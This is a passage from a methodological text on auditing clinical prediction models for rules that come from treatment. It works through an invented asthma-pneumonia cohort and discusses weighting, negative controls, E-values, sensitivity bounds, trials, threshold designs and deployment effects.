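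That check measures consistency, and a consistent model can still be wrong. In their main evaluation, Sperrin and colleagues constructed the outcomes under each strategy from the same treatment effects they had built into the models, so the good calibration they found is weak evidence that those effects were right. They tried other effect sizes, which made little difference across the whole cohort, and then applied Keogh and Van Geloven's method as a more independent test.

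The two-part model now appeared miscalibrated, in the same direction for men and women. But a few patients had very large weights, so the weighted data contained only about as much information as a small fraction of the cohort. When the investigators estimated the treatments' effects under the same assumptions, the effects came out reversed. They suspected that unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients remained. So even with records from 4 million people, the miscalibration could have come from the model, the weights or both.

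## Checking whether the records can support the verdict

Unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients can make a sound model look faulty or a dangerous one look safe. The second error is worse, because an auditor who has cleared a rule has no reason to check it again.

### How an audit clears the asthma rule

In a version of the invented cohort with one change, doctors still send 900 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients to intensive care, but they now judge severity at the bedside and leave out the 100 mild cases. Nobody records what the doctors saw. Without intensive care, 8% of those 100 patients die. The untreated risk for all 1,000 is still 20%, so it must be 21.3% among the 900 who were treated. Intensive care again multiplies the risk by 0.3.

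About 58 of the treated patients and 8 of the untreated ones die, so an ordinary model learns a risk of 6.6%. The auditor weights the untreated patients to represent the whole group. Each of the 8 deaths counts ten times, which gives an estimated untreated risk of 8%. Patients without asthma have an untreated risk of 10%, so asthma looks protective in both the audit and the model.

| Invented asthmatic patients | Treatment unrelated to severity | Mild cases left out |
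|---|---|---|
| Deaths outside intensive care | 20 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Model's prediction | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Weighted estimate of untreated risk | 20% | 8% |
| True untreated risk | 20% | 20% |
| Estimated observed-to-expected ratio | 2.70 | 1.22 |
| True observed-to-expected ratio | 2.70 | 3.05 |

The weighted AUROC for the whole cohort is now also wrongly higher for the model with the asthma rule (0.51) than for a model that gives the true untreated risks (0.49). A doubly robust estimate is no better, because an outcome model fitted to the untreated patients also gives a risk of 8%.

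Confounding by indication usually makes the risk without treatment look low. The risk can look high instead when doctors withhold intensive care from people who are too ill to benefit or who have refused it. An auditor therefore needs to know which kind of patient went untreated.

### A warning sign in real intensive-care data

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, found strong signs of this problem in three large intensive-care databases. They estimated how mechanical ventilation affected deaths in hospital among the patients who received it, adjusting for age, sex, a standard severity score and physiological measurements. In all three databases, ventilation appeared to increase mortality. They took this as a near-certain sign of unrecorded confounders, because doctors mostly ventilate patients who need it to survive.

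The invented records contain a similar clue. When doctors leave out the mild cases, intensive care appears to cut deaths by only 20% among asthmatic patients (from 8% to 6.4%), but by 70% among the others. An auditor should therefore always calculate the treatment effect that the same data and method imply. If a treatment that is known to work looks useless or harmful, the estimate of untreated risk is probably too low.

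Plečko and colleagues also proposed a way to find confounders missing from the records. The auditor shows a doctor two patients, one treated and one not, and asks why the decisions differed. Asking doctors to list confounders is unlikely to work well, because they rarely think in those terms. The best pairs have the same recorded facts, or a treated patient who looks healthier than the untreated one on every recorded measure, because the recorded facts then can't explain why only one was treated. When exact matches are scarce, the auditor can pair patients with the same estimated chance of treatment.

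The researchers have not yet tried this with doctors. In a partly simulated dataset, closely matched pairs were more likely than random pairs to reveal a hidden confounder, but the calculation assumed an expert who notices every difference. In real records, the researchers used clinical notes in place of the doctors' knowledge. A language model estimated each patient's chance of ventilation from the notes and measurements. For each of 2,000 pairs, the program deleted one condition at a time from the treated patient's notes and checked whether the estimated chance fell by more than 1%.

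The investigators considered 17 of the 20 conditions that this search found most often to be highly plausible confounders, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Yet adjusting for them did not significantly change the estimated effect of ventilation. Plečko and colleagues suspect that the notes mention these conditions for too few of the patients who had them. Another reason could be that any notes written after ventilation began may describe its consequences, such as a collapsed lung, which was one of the 20 conditions.

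For the asthma rule, an auditor could pair an asthmatic patient who went to intensive care with one of the same age and blood oxygen who stayed on the ward, and ask the admitting doctor what was different. This works only if the doctor remembers the patients and can put the reason into words.

### Too few untreated patients

If the doctors in the invented example sent all 1,000 asthmatic patients to intensive care, overlap would fail completely, but software might still print an estimate. Suppose the auditor fits a logistic regression to the untreated patients, with a penalty that shrinks coefficients the data do not support. None of these patients has asthma, so the program sets the asthma coefficient to zero and predicts the same 10% risk for asthmatic patients as for everyone else. The auditor would report a ratio of 1.67 (100 estimated deaths against the 60 predicted by the model being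 audited) when the true ratio is 3.33.

Without such extrapolation, the untreated risk could be anything from 0% to 100%. If we assume that intensive care never kills anyone who would have lived without it, the lower limit rises to 6%, because the 60 patients who died in intensive care would also have died outside it. But the model also predicts 6%, so even with this assumption the records can't show that the rule understates the untreated risk.

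Boyer and colleagues warn that overlap may often fail in prediction datasets, because people assemble them for several purposes without considering who was eligible for a treatment.

Near-failures are harder to notice. If 10 asthmatic patients stayed out of intensive care and 2 of them died, the estimate would still be 20%, but each death would count 100 times and the 95% confidence interval would run from 6% to 51%. With 20 deaths among 100 patients, the interval is 13% to 29%. (These intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small counts better than the simpler formula behind the earlier figure of 12% to 28%.) When doctors leave the mild cases out of intensive care, 8 deaths among 100 give an interval of 4% to 15%, which misses the true risk of 20% because a confidence interval accounts for chance but not for hidden differences in severity.

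Two plots help an auditor find weak overlap. The first shows the estimated chance of treatment separately for treated and untreated patients. Any range that contains only treated patients provides no evidence about untreated risk. The second shows the weights. The weights of the untreated patients in a group should add up to about the size of the whole group, as they do when 100 untreated patients with a weight of 10 each represent all 1,000 asthmatic patients. If the total is much smaller, some kinds of patient have no untreated patients to represent them.

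The weights also give an *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would provide the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

This calculation gives 5,000 for the 8,200 untreated patients in the invented cohort, which looks ample, but only 100 for the asthmatic patients alone. The auditor should therefore make both plots and do this calculation within the group that the suspect rule concerns.

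Analysts often cap large weights to stabilize an estimate, but this can hide a treatment-driven rule. With a cap of 5, the 200 weighted deaths among asthmatic patients in the original cohort become 100, and their untreated risk appears to be 10%, the same as everyone else's. Another remedy, used in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025), is an average that gives most weight to patients who could easily have been either treated or untreated. This works well when overlap is weak, but a group that doctors always treat gets zero weight, so the result no longer applies to that group.

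None of these plots can reveal hidden severity. In both versions of the invented cohort, doctors leave out 100 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients, so the plots look identical.

### Faults that are common in clinical records

**Records may be vague about treatment.** The weighting method assumes that "intensive care" means the same thing for everyone. Boyer and colleagues note that health records often don't meet this assumption, because hospitals collect treatment data passively and the same entry can cover different versions of care. Suppose that 50 of the 100 asthmatic patients recorded as outside intensive care received equivalent treatment on an ordinary ward. If 3 of them died, along with 10 of the other 50, the estimated untreated risk would fall from 20% to 13%.

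Missing times can cause errors in the other direction. If 18 of the 900 patients chosen for intensive care died while waiting for a bed, the records would list them as untreated. The auditor would then count 38 deaths among 118 patients and estimate a risk of 32%. To avoid this, the auditor needs the time of the decision as well as the time of the transfer.

**Tests may be missing because nobody was worried.** The New Zealand records behind the PREDICT heart model show how large this problem can be. In *Making predictions under interventions*, Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024) needed follow-up visits to see who had stopped smoking or lowered their blood pressure, but doctors recorded these visits only when they or the patient thought them relevant. Of 453,451 people, 110,250 had a follow-up within two years. Of those, 29% had diabetes, compared with 5% of the rest.

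Lin and colleagues weighted the people who returned to represent those who did not, which works only if the records contain the reasons for returning. Their results also depended heavily on the method. They estimated that lowering high blood pressure would reduce the median five-year risk from 4.9% to between 3.2% and 4.5%, and both ends of that range came from methods designed to estimate causal effects.

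Test orders cause leakage in a sepsis model, but orders placed before the treatment decision are useful in a model of who receives treatment. They reflect the doctor's suspicion, which is one of the things that model needs to adjust for.

Earlier treatment may change a patient's severity. Suppose a patient receives oxygen on the first day, and on the second day the doctor decides whether to move the patient to intensive care, based partly on breathing rate. The breathing rate affects both the transfer and survival, so the auditor must adjust for it. But the oxygen also affects the breathing rate, so holding that rate fixed in a regression removes part of the oxygen's benefit from the estimate.

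Weighting each decision separately avoids this conflict if the records contain everything that influenced each decision. In the earlier example of a ward where patients deteriorated on the second day, an auditor without that day's observations could not calculate the weights and might report 7.1% instead of 14%. Long treatment courses also leave few patients to estimate from. A patient with an 80% chance of staying untreated at each of ten daily decisions has a final weight of 9.3 if they stay untreated throughout. At 50% a day, the weight is 1,024, and the auditor would need about a thousand such patients to expect one who stayed untreated throughout.

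### Negative controls

An auditor can test for hidden bias with a *negative control*, by looking for an association that should not exist. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes negative control outcomes, which the treatment cannot affect, and negative control exposures, which cannot affect the outcome. The control must also share the suspected source of bias with the comparison the auditor cares about.

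Fluoroquinolones are antibiotics that may cause seizures, but the infections they treat might also contribute. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* suggests repeating the analysis with macrolides, which doctors prescribe for the same respiratory infections and which do not increase seizure risk. If macrolides also appear to raise the risk, the infections are a likely reason.

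For the asthma rule, one candidate control is the number of hospital admissions in the year before the pneumonia. Intensive care can't change that number, so treated and untreated asthmatic patients should have similar numbers after weighting. If the treated patients had more admissions, they were probably frailer before treatment. But the two groups could have equal numbers of past admissions and still differ in how ill they looked on arrival. A blood culture taken on arrival would be a better control because its result depends on the present infection and later care can't alter it, but it works only if doctors take a culture from every patient.

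A clear association in a negative control is therefore more informative than its absence. Bots and colleagues give several reasons for a false null result, including opposing biases that cancel out and a control that lacks one of the important confounders. Small numbers can also produce one. If 15% of the 900 treated asthmatic patients and 10% of the 100 untreated ones had a positive culture, a study of that size would miss the difference about two times in three.

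*Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* compared three ways of identifying breast cancer patients in health records, using hip fracture and appendicitis as negative control outcomes. Four appendicitis results were significant before correction for multiple testing, but none of the 18 tests was significant after it. The investigators were careful to say that this did not show an absence of bias.

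The choice of control also depends on how clinicians detect the outcome. Hospitals record nearly every death on their wards, but a diagnosis appears in the records only if someone looks for it. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* explains that a negative control outcome for this problem must depend on the same unmeasured reasons for looking. A broken hip would be a poor control for a mild infection, since almost everyone with a broken hip gets an X-ray.

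Many published studies leave readers unable to judge such choices. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison. They recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result. They also mention ranking the controls by reliability beforehand when a study uses several, because an average of conflicting results can look like no bias.

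### The E-value

The *E-value* measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away an association completely. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the formula for a risk ratio RR:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If RR is below 1, the analyst first replaces it with 1/RR.

In the original invented cohort, the risk ratio for intensive care is 0.3 (inverse 3.33), which gives an E-value of 6.1. The model's 7.4% would be the true untreated risk only if a hidden factor accounted for the whole apparent benefit of intensive care. That factor would need risk ratios of at least 6.1 with both treatment and death. The 95% confidence limit closest to no effect is a risk ratio of 0.48, which gives an E-value of 3.6.

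When the doctors leave out the mild cases, the risk ratio is 0.8 and the E-value is only 1.8. The confidence interval includes 1, so the E-value for the limit is 1, the lowest possible. This calculation is little use to the auditor, who needs to know how strong a confounder would have to be to *hide* a benefit. The formula behind the E-value can be turned around to find out. If a hidden factor has a risk ratio of *a* with treatment and *b* with death, it can distort the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

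a × b / (a + b − 1)

For a true risk ratio of 0.3 to appear as 0.8, confounding by severity must inflate it by a factor of 2.67. If severe cases die six times as often as mild ones, severe pneumonia must be at least four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones. Doctors who reserve intensive care for people who look very ill could easily produce such a difference.

VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, give no cut-off for calling an E-value large or small, because its meaning depends on the outcome and on what the analyst has already adjusted for. They recommend reporting it for both the estimate and the confidence limit, naming the suspected confounders, and comparing it with the associations of variables the study measured. They say that if three or four important confounders are known to be missing,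 the data probably cannot give a reasonable estimate and are the wrong data for the question. An auditor whose records lack bedside severity, treatment times and treatment limits is close to that situation.

### Bounds on the model's performance

An auditor can assume that hidden confounding is limited, rather than absent, and calculate the range of results possible within that limit. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) developed this approach for measures such as calibration, squared error and the true-positive rate.

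Consider patients with the same recorded facts. Let *r* be the death rate among those who went untreated and *u* the share who went untreated. Suppose that, without treatment, the treated patients would have died at most Γ times as often as the untreated ones, and at least 1/Γ times as often. The untreated risk of the whole group then lies between

r × (u + (1 − u)/Γ) and r × (u + (1 − u) × Γ)

When Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding and both limits equal *r*. In the invented example of asthmatic patients whose mild cases stayed out of intensive care, *r* is 8% and *u* is 0.1. If Γ = 2, the upper limit is 8% × (0.1 + 0.9 × 2) = 15.2%. Dividing the limits by the model's prediction of 6.6% gives bounds on its observed-to-expected ratio.

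| Γ | Untreated risk, asthma | Untreated risk, others | Observed-to-expected ratio, asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 10% | 1.22 |
| 1.25 | 6.6–9.8% | 9.8–10.3% | 1.00–1.49 |
| 1.5 | 5.6–11.6% | 9.7–10.5% | 0.85–1.77 |
| 2 | 4.4–15.2% | 9.5–11.0% | 0.67–2.32 |
| 3 | 3.2–22.4% | 9.3–12.0% | 0.49–3.41 |

At Γ = 1.25 the ranges for the two groups meet. With any stronger hidden confounding, the records would also be consistent with asthma being dangerous, so even a modest amount is enough to put the protective finding in doubt. The true value of Γ for the asthmatic patients is 2.67. Their range widens quickly because 90% of them were treated, and the records don't show what would have happened to those patients without treatment.

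In the original cohort, where *r* is 20%, the model's prediction of 7.4% falls within the bounds only when Γ is at least 3.33. At Γ = 3.33, the treated asthmatic patients would have had a 6% risk of death without intensive care. This is the same as their death rate with it, so intensive care would have saved none of them.

Rambachan and colleagues demonstrated the method on 372,346 loan applications to an Australian bank, which could observe defaults only on the roughly one-third it funded. A credit score's AUROC was 0.637 if unfunded applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as similar funded ones, and between 0.575 and 0.705 if they could have defaulted up to 1.5 times as often. The score also had a larger squared error for people with lower incomes. That difference could disappear only if the factor of 1.5 were raised to at least 1.69, which the investigators call the breakdown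 level. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* similarly estimates the least hidden confounding that would make a zero treatment effect possible.

The auditor still has to decide which values of Γ are believable. Rambachan and colleagues argue that it is easier to reason about how much outcomes might differ than about how an unrecorded fact influenced other people's decisions. For comparison, the auditor can remove a recorded severity measure, such as blood oxygen, and repeat the analysis. If removing blood oxygen alone changes the estimated untreated risk by a factor of 1.5, a factor of 1.25 from an unrecorded fact is quite believable.

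Limits on a risk ratio can also give very sick patients an impossible risk, since three times 40% is 120%. *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects* (2026) instead limits the odds ratio, which always gives a risk below 100%. The hidden severity in the invented cohort amounts to an odds ratio of about 3.1. For outcomes that depend on the length of follow-up, *Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (2025) extends bounds on survival time to patient registries and health records with hidden confounding.

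Bounds can become more informative when something unrelated to the patients affects who gets treated. Rambachan and colleagues mention the shift or day on which a patient arrives at the hospital. Suppose that on nights when the invented intensive-care unit is nearly full, 80% of asthmatic patients stay out of it and 17% of those die. These deaths amount to 13.6% of all asthmatic patients arriving on those nights, so the untreated risk for asthmatic patients is at least 13.6%, even if every patient who got a bed would have survived without it. This is higher than the 10% risk of other patients, which shows that the rule is treatment-driven without needing a record of severity. The argument holds only if patients arriving on those nights are no sicker than usual and the nearly full unit does not harm them in some other way.

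### Confirmed, not detected or not testable

When an audit report gives only "pass" or "fail", missing evidence counts as a pass. A better rule adds a third verdict for insufficient evidence and sets the thresholds before anyone sees the results.

- **Confirmed.** The estimated untreated risk is clearly above the model's prediction for the suspect group, and remains so after allowing for chance and for the largest hidden confounding that the doctors find believable.
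- **Not detected.** The group has enough untreated patients, the records contain the main reasons for treatment, and the highest untreated risk within the same allowances is too close to the prediction to change the decision.
- **Not testable with these data.** The records cannot support either of the other verdicts.

In the original invented cohort, the rule is confirmed. The lower confidence limit of 13% is well above the prediction of 7.4%. Even at that limit, the prediction could be right only if, without intensive care, the treated asthmatic patients would have died about half as often as the untreated ones. Confounding by indication would instead make the treated patients more likely to die. When doctors leave out the mild cases, the verdict is "not testable", because severity is missing and a Γ of 1.25 would overturn the result. An auditor who looked only at the weighted estimate of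 8% would have cleared the model.

A verdict of "not detected" applies only to one rule, one treatment and one set of patients. The report should therefore state the number of untreated patients in the group, the confidence interval, the breakdown level and the confounders the doctors named. If another hospital treats a different share of its asthmatic patients, the auditor there has to repeat the work.

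By this standard, the Pittsburgh asthma rule cannot be tested with the data that produced it, because they include no patients treated at home and no record of intensive care.

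## Using trials, thresholds and deployment to test a suspected rule

When hospital records cannot show whether treatment produced a suspected rule, the auditor needs patients whose treatment did not depend on how ill they looked. Randomized trials provide such patients, because chance decides who receives the treatment. On average, the untreated control arm has the same mix of illness as the treated arm, including signs that nobody recorded. It also includes every kind of patient the trial enrolled.

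### Scoring a model on a control arm

The auditor can run the model on the data recorded when each control patient joined the trial, and compare the predictions with the patients' actual outcomes. Within the trial, this directly measures the model's counterfactual performance. But trial patients often differ from those a hospital treats, so the result may not apply to the hospital.

Voter, Dahabreh and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models*, carry the result over to the hospital's own patients in three steps:

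1. For each control patient, calculate the error of the model's prediction. Then fit a second model that estimates the average error for patients with given recorded facts.
2. Apply the second model to every patient in the hospital's records.
3. Average the estimated errors.

In symbols, with L for the error and s for the score as before:

error without treatment = E[ E[L(Y, s) | X, control arm] | hospital patients ]

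The hospital's own treatments and outcomes play no part in this calculation, so it still works where those records are unusable.

Suppose doctors elsewhere did not yet know whether intensive care helps in pneumonia and ran a trial. The control arm, which receives no intensive care, has 200 patients with asthma and 200 without. Of these, 40 of the patients with asthma and 20 of the others die. An auditor scores the model that contains the asthma rule on these 400 patients, then applies the result to the original invented cohort, where only a tenth of patients have asthma.

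| Model with the asthma rule | Asthma | No asthma | Whole control arm | Carried over to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.176 | 0.090 | 0.133 | 0.099 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 2.70 | 1.08 | 1.80 | 1.21 |

The last column matches the results of weighting the hospital's own untreated patients. In the version of the cohort where doctors left out the mild cases, weighting wrongly indicated that the rule was not treatment-driven, but the trial would still show that it was.

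Randomization makes the trial's two arms comparable with each other, but not with hospital patients. The method therefore assumes that patients with the same recorded facts would have the same outcomes in the trial and in the hospital. If the trial had enrolled only mild asthmatic cases, and nobody had recorded severity, 8% of the asthmatic controls would have died and the auditor would have cleared the rule again.

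The trial must also include every kind of patient the hospital treats. This seriously limits the use of trials to test treatment-driven rules, because doctors are unlikely to enroll a group they believe always needs treatment.

Voter and colleagues recommend running the analysis on the hospital's records as well and comparing the two results. If they disagree, at least one assumption is wrong, though the auditor cannot tell which from the data. If they agree, both could still be wrong by a similar amount in the same direction. When the auditor has good reason to trust both, pooling the trial and hospital data gives a more precise estimate.

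Voter and colleagues tried this on the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which enrolled American heart patients from 1975 to 1979. Patients could join a trial of bypass surgery or, if they declined, an observational study of the same treatments. The analysis included 1,686 people and tested a model of death within ten years. The trial and observational records gave similar Brier scores for a strategy of operating on everyone. For a strategy of drugs alone, the scores differed slightly, although their confidence intervals overlapped substantially. One possible reason for the difference is that the study did not record earlier operations on other arteries, which predict long-term survival. The drugs-only comparison was the less reassuring of the two, and it is the relevant one for a model of untreated risk.

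### Borrowing a treatment effect from trials

Auditors often have no access to a trial's patient records, but they can read its published result. Lin and colleagues tested how much difference this makes by comparing three ways of estimating how a treatment or lifestyle change would alter a patient's risk. They used the New Zealand PREDICT model of five-year cardiovascular risk.

The first was to alter the model's inputs, for example from "current smoker" to "ex-smoker", and read off the new prediction. The second estimated the effect from the New Zealand records by weighting. The third took the effect from published reviews of earlier studies. For the last two methods, they multiplied the original prediction by a risk ratio:

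risk with the treatment = predicted risk × risk ratio

| Change | Altered inputs | Weighted records | Published effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Lowering blood pressure without drugs | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Starting blood pressure drugs | 1.12 | 1.16 | 0.73 |
| Lowering cholesterol without drugs | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Starting cholesterol drugs | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |

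All three methods gave similar answers for smoking, but only the published effect showed a benefit from blood pressure drugs. People with untreated high blood pressure had a median risk of 3.9%. Their estimated risk on the drugs was 2.9% using the published effect, and 3.9% and 4.5% using the other two methods. The ratio of 1.12 also depends on the assumption that the drugs lower blood pressure to 130 mmHg. When the researchers changed only the medication entry, the ratio was 1.41.

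Lin and colleagues considered an increase in risk implausible and almost certainly a sign of remaining confounding. Chance may also have contributed, because the confidence interval for the weighted estimate (0.69 to 1.62) includes the published 0.73. The analysis of the New Zealand records did not reproduce an effect that trials had already established.

The trials behind published treatment effects may have studied different patients, and using one risk ratio for everyone assumes that the relative benefit is the same for all patients. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that the original prediction is a risk under current care, since many people in the cohort later started treatment. Multiplying it by a risk ratio therefore counts some of the benefit twice. For the invented asthmatic patients, 7.4% × 0.3 gives a risk of 2.2% with intensive care, when the true figure is 6%.

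An auditor looking for a treatment-driven rule can use the published ratio in the other direction. Dividing the deaths among treated patients by the ratio estimates how many of them would have died without treatment:

untreated deaths = (deaths among treated patients ÷ risk ratio) + deaths among untreated patients

When the invented doctors leave the mild asthmatic cases out of intensive care, about 58 treated patients and 8 untreated ones die. If a trial has found a risk ratio of 0.3, the estimate is that 192 + 8, or 200, of the 1,000 patients would have died without treatment. This matches the true untreated risk of 20%, whereas weighting gave 8%. The calculation never compares treated patients with untreated ones, so it does not matter that the treated patients were sicker. It works even if every asthmatic patient went to intensive care.

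The estimate depends heavily on the ratio. The untreated risk would be 12% with a ratio of 0.5 and 30% with a ratio of 0.2. Even 12% is well above the model's prediction of 6.6% and above the 10% risk of other patients. The auditor also needs to know who received the treatment.

### Comparing patients on either side of a threshold

Hospitals often start a treatment when a measurement or score reaches a fixed value. Patients just below that value are nearly identical to patients just above it, but only the second group receives the treatment. A *regression discontinuity* analysis fits one line to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above it, and measures the gap where they meet:

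effect at threshold c = (average outcome just above c) − (average outcome just below c)

If the invented hospital sent everyone with a severity score of 50 or more to intensive care, 18% of asthmatic patients scoring 49 might die, compared with 5.4% of those scoring 50. Without intensive care, about 18% of the patients scoring 50 would have died, so a model that predicts 5.4% for them has learned the effect of the treatment. An unrecorded difference in severity could explain the gap only if it also changed abruptly at a score of 50.

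An analyst searching a risk curve for jumps looks for the same pattern but has to guess whether doctors were following a threshold. Here the hospital's written rule explains the jump. The result applies only near the threshold, so it provides little evidence about patients scoring 20 or 80.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used this design at Stanford Hospital in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. The Epic Deterioration Index uses 31 clinical measures to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reached 65, the patient's nurse and doctor received an alert to meet and work through a checklist. The study included 9,938 patients, but the main analysis used only the 963 whose highest score was within 7 points of 65.

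At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or treatment for cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The estimated change in deaths was a fall of 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6.

Three checks supported the design. Scores did not bunch on one side of 65; bunching would have suggested that staff were manipulating them. Patients on the two sides were similar in age and other illnesses. The researchers also repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the hospital had calculated but not shown to staff, and found no significant gap at 65, as expected if the alert had caused the difference in the main analysis.

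The main result is less secure than these checks suggest, because the interval included zero when Gallo and colleagues used patients more than 9 points from the threshold. Staff also decide whether to call a rapid response team or move a patient to intensive care, so a meeting prompted by the alert could make them do so less often without making patients any healthier.

This study measured the effect of an alert and the response to it. To test a treatment-driven rule, the auditor needs a threshold that governs the treatment itself and enough patients from the suspect group on both sides of it. A threshold on the suspect model's own score may not divide the group this way. In the invented hospital, all asthmatic patients would score 7.4%, so none would be above a treatment threshold of 8% predicted risk. A threshold based on blood pressure or oxygen would be more useful, because the suspected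 rule cannot affect who reaches it.

### Thresholds and models that change

The standard analysis assumes a fixed model and threshold, but hospitals update both. Earlier patients' outcomes then affect later patients' scores and therefore their treatment. Two patients who both score 12% today might have scored 9% and 16% under last month's model, so they may not be comparable.

Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, handle this by calculating *counterfactual risks*. These are the scores a patient would have received under every earlier version of the model and threshold. The method compares treated and untreated patients whose whole set of scores is similar. Its target is the average effect for patients with score r when patient i arrives:

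βᵢ(r) = E[Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) | Rᵢ = r]

The analyst fits separate outcome curves for treated and untreated patients, using their current scores and a summary of how those scores differ between versions. The analyst then uses the curves to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment, and averages the differences, giving more weight to patients whose scores are close to r.

Updates can help because they let us compare similar patients who were treated differently. For example, patients with a predicted risk of 12% receive treatment while the threshold is 10% but not after it rises to 15%. The hospital has to keep every version of the model, every threshold and the original inputs, or nobody can recalculate the scores.

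The evidence so far comes from simulations that combine real patient characteristics with simulated outcomes. In one, a prevention program adjusted its threshold so that it could invite 30% of patients. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points at the threshold, close to the true figure of 24.7. It was less accurate in a simulation where the model was regularly recalibrated, estimating an effect of 0.132 (interval 0.039 to 0.225) when the true effect was 0.090. Over 2,000 repetitions of each simulation, the method still had less bias and smaller errors than four alternatives.

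Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues advise hospitals to delay the first update, make small changes and update infrequently, because a model that changes too fast can follow random noise. The method assumes that staff do not alter a patient's inputs to get a different decision. It measures the effect of assigning the treatment, which is smaller than the effect of receiving it if doctors often ignore the assignment.

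### Why accuracy after deployment is weak evidence

Many hospitals check a deployed model by measuring its accuracy again. This is a poor test of safety because the model may have changed the outcomes it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives two clinical examples. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Patients with a high predicted risk of readmission can get extra help and then stay out of hospital, which makes the prediction look wrong.

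van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a harmful model keeps its accuracy. Their hypothetical example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital that has treated everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival for six months from the tumor's growth rate, and treats only patients with a good predicted outcome. Patients with fast-growing tumors have shorter survival, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most.

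In a version with invented numbers, the hospital has 500 patients with fast-growing tumors and 500 with slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40% of the first group and 60% of the second survive for six months. Without it, survival falls to 20% in the first group and stays at 60% in the second. Before deployment, the model's AUROC is 0.60. After the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumors, 100 more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

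The proof covers a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody. It now treats only the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome, and the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions:

- The AUROC stays the same or rises if treatment never lowers the chance of the outcome in either group, that is, if P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) ≥ P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x) for both values of x.
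- When the outcome is a good one, such as survival, the policy harms a group if it withdraws a treatment that had raised that group's chance of the outcome, or starts one that lowers it.

Both conditions hold in the radiotherapy example. Neither involves the model's accuracy on past data, so a high AUROC before deployment does not protect against harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect. They found harmful policies that preserved or raised the AUROC even without extreme treatment effects, and some raised it by more than 0.1.

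The asthma rule works differently because the outcome is death and doctors treat the patients at *high* predicted risk. The second row of this table shows what happens if the invented hospital follows the model and keeps all asthmatic patients out of intensive care, with no change for the others. The third row shows a helpful model at another invented hospital, which has never used intensive care. Its 1,000 high-risk patients have a 20% risk of death, and its 1,000 low-risk patients have a 10% risk. The hospital then starts sending the high-risk patients to intensive care, which again multiplies their risk by 0.3.

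| Invented policy | Deaths before | Deaths after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold radiotherapy from fast-growing tumors | 500 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Withhold intensive care from asthmatic patients | 911 | 1,037 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Start intensive care for high-risk patients | 300 | 160 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The AUROC rises with the first harmful policy and falls with the second. It falls most with the policy that saves lives, so a hospital that removed any model whose AUROC fell would remove the helpful one. To interpret the change, an auditor must know whom the hospital treated before, whom it treats now and whether the outcome is good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues provide a table for this in their simple setting, but recommend it only for judging past deployments that had no proper evaluation. Their proof does not cover the second row, because the invented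 hospital had treated some patients in both groups.

Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated only if deployment changes nobody's treatment, or changes treatment only where it has no effect. Stable calibration therefore suggests that the model has not changed patients' outcomes.

A change in calibration can show whether a group's death rate has risen or fallen. If the model was well calibrated in the group beforehand, the observed-to-expected ratio is the group's death rate now divided by its death rate before. The ratio would be 2.70 for the asthmatic patients in the second row and 0.30 for the high-risk patients in the third. But a new drug or a bad winter could also change it.

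If doctors ignore the score, its accuracy stays the same and the rule remains hidden until someone starts acting on the score. Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of Epic's second sepsis model on data collected immediately after each health system began using it. Their results help other hospitals know what accuracy to expect, but cannot show whether the alerts helped patients. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that a claim about the effect of acting on a prediction needs a causal or comparative study.

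### Silent running, staged introduction and randomized trials

A hospital can introduce a model in several ways, which differ in what they can show about a treatment-driven rule.

| Approach | What happens | What it can reveal about the rule | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
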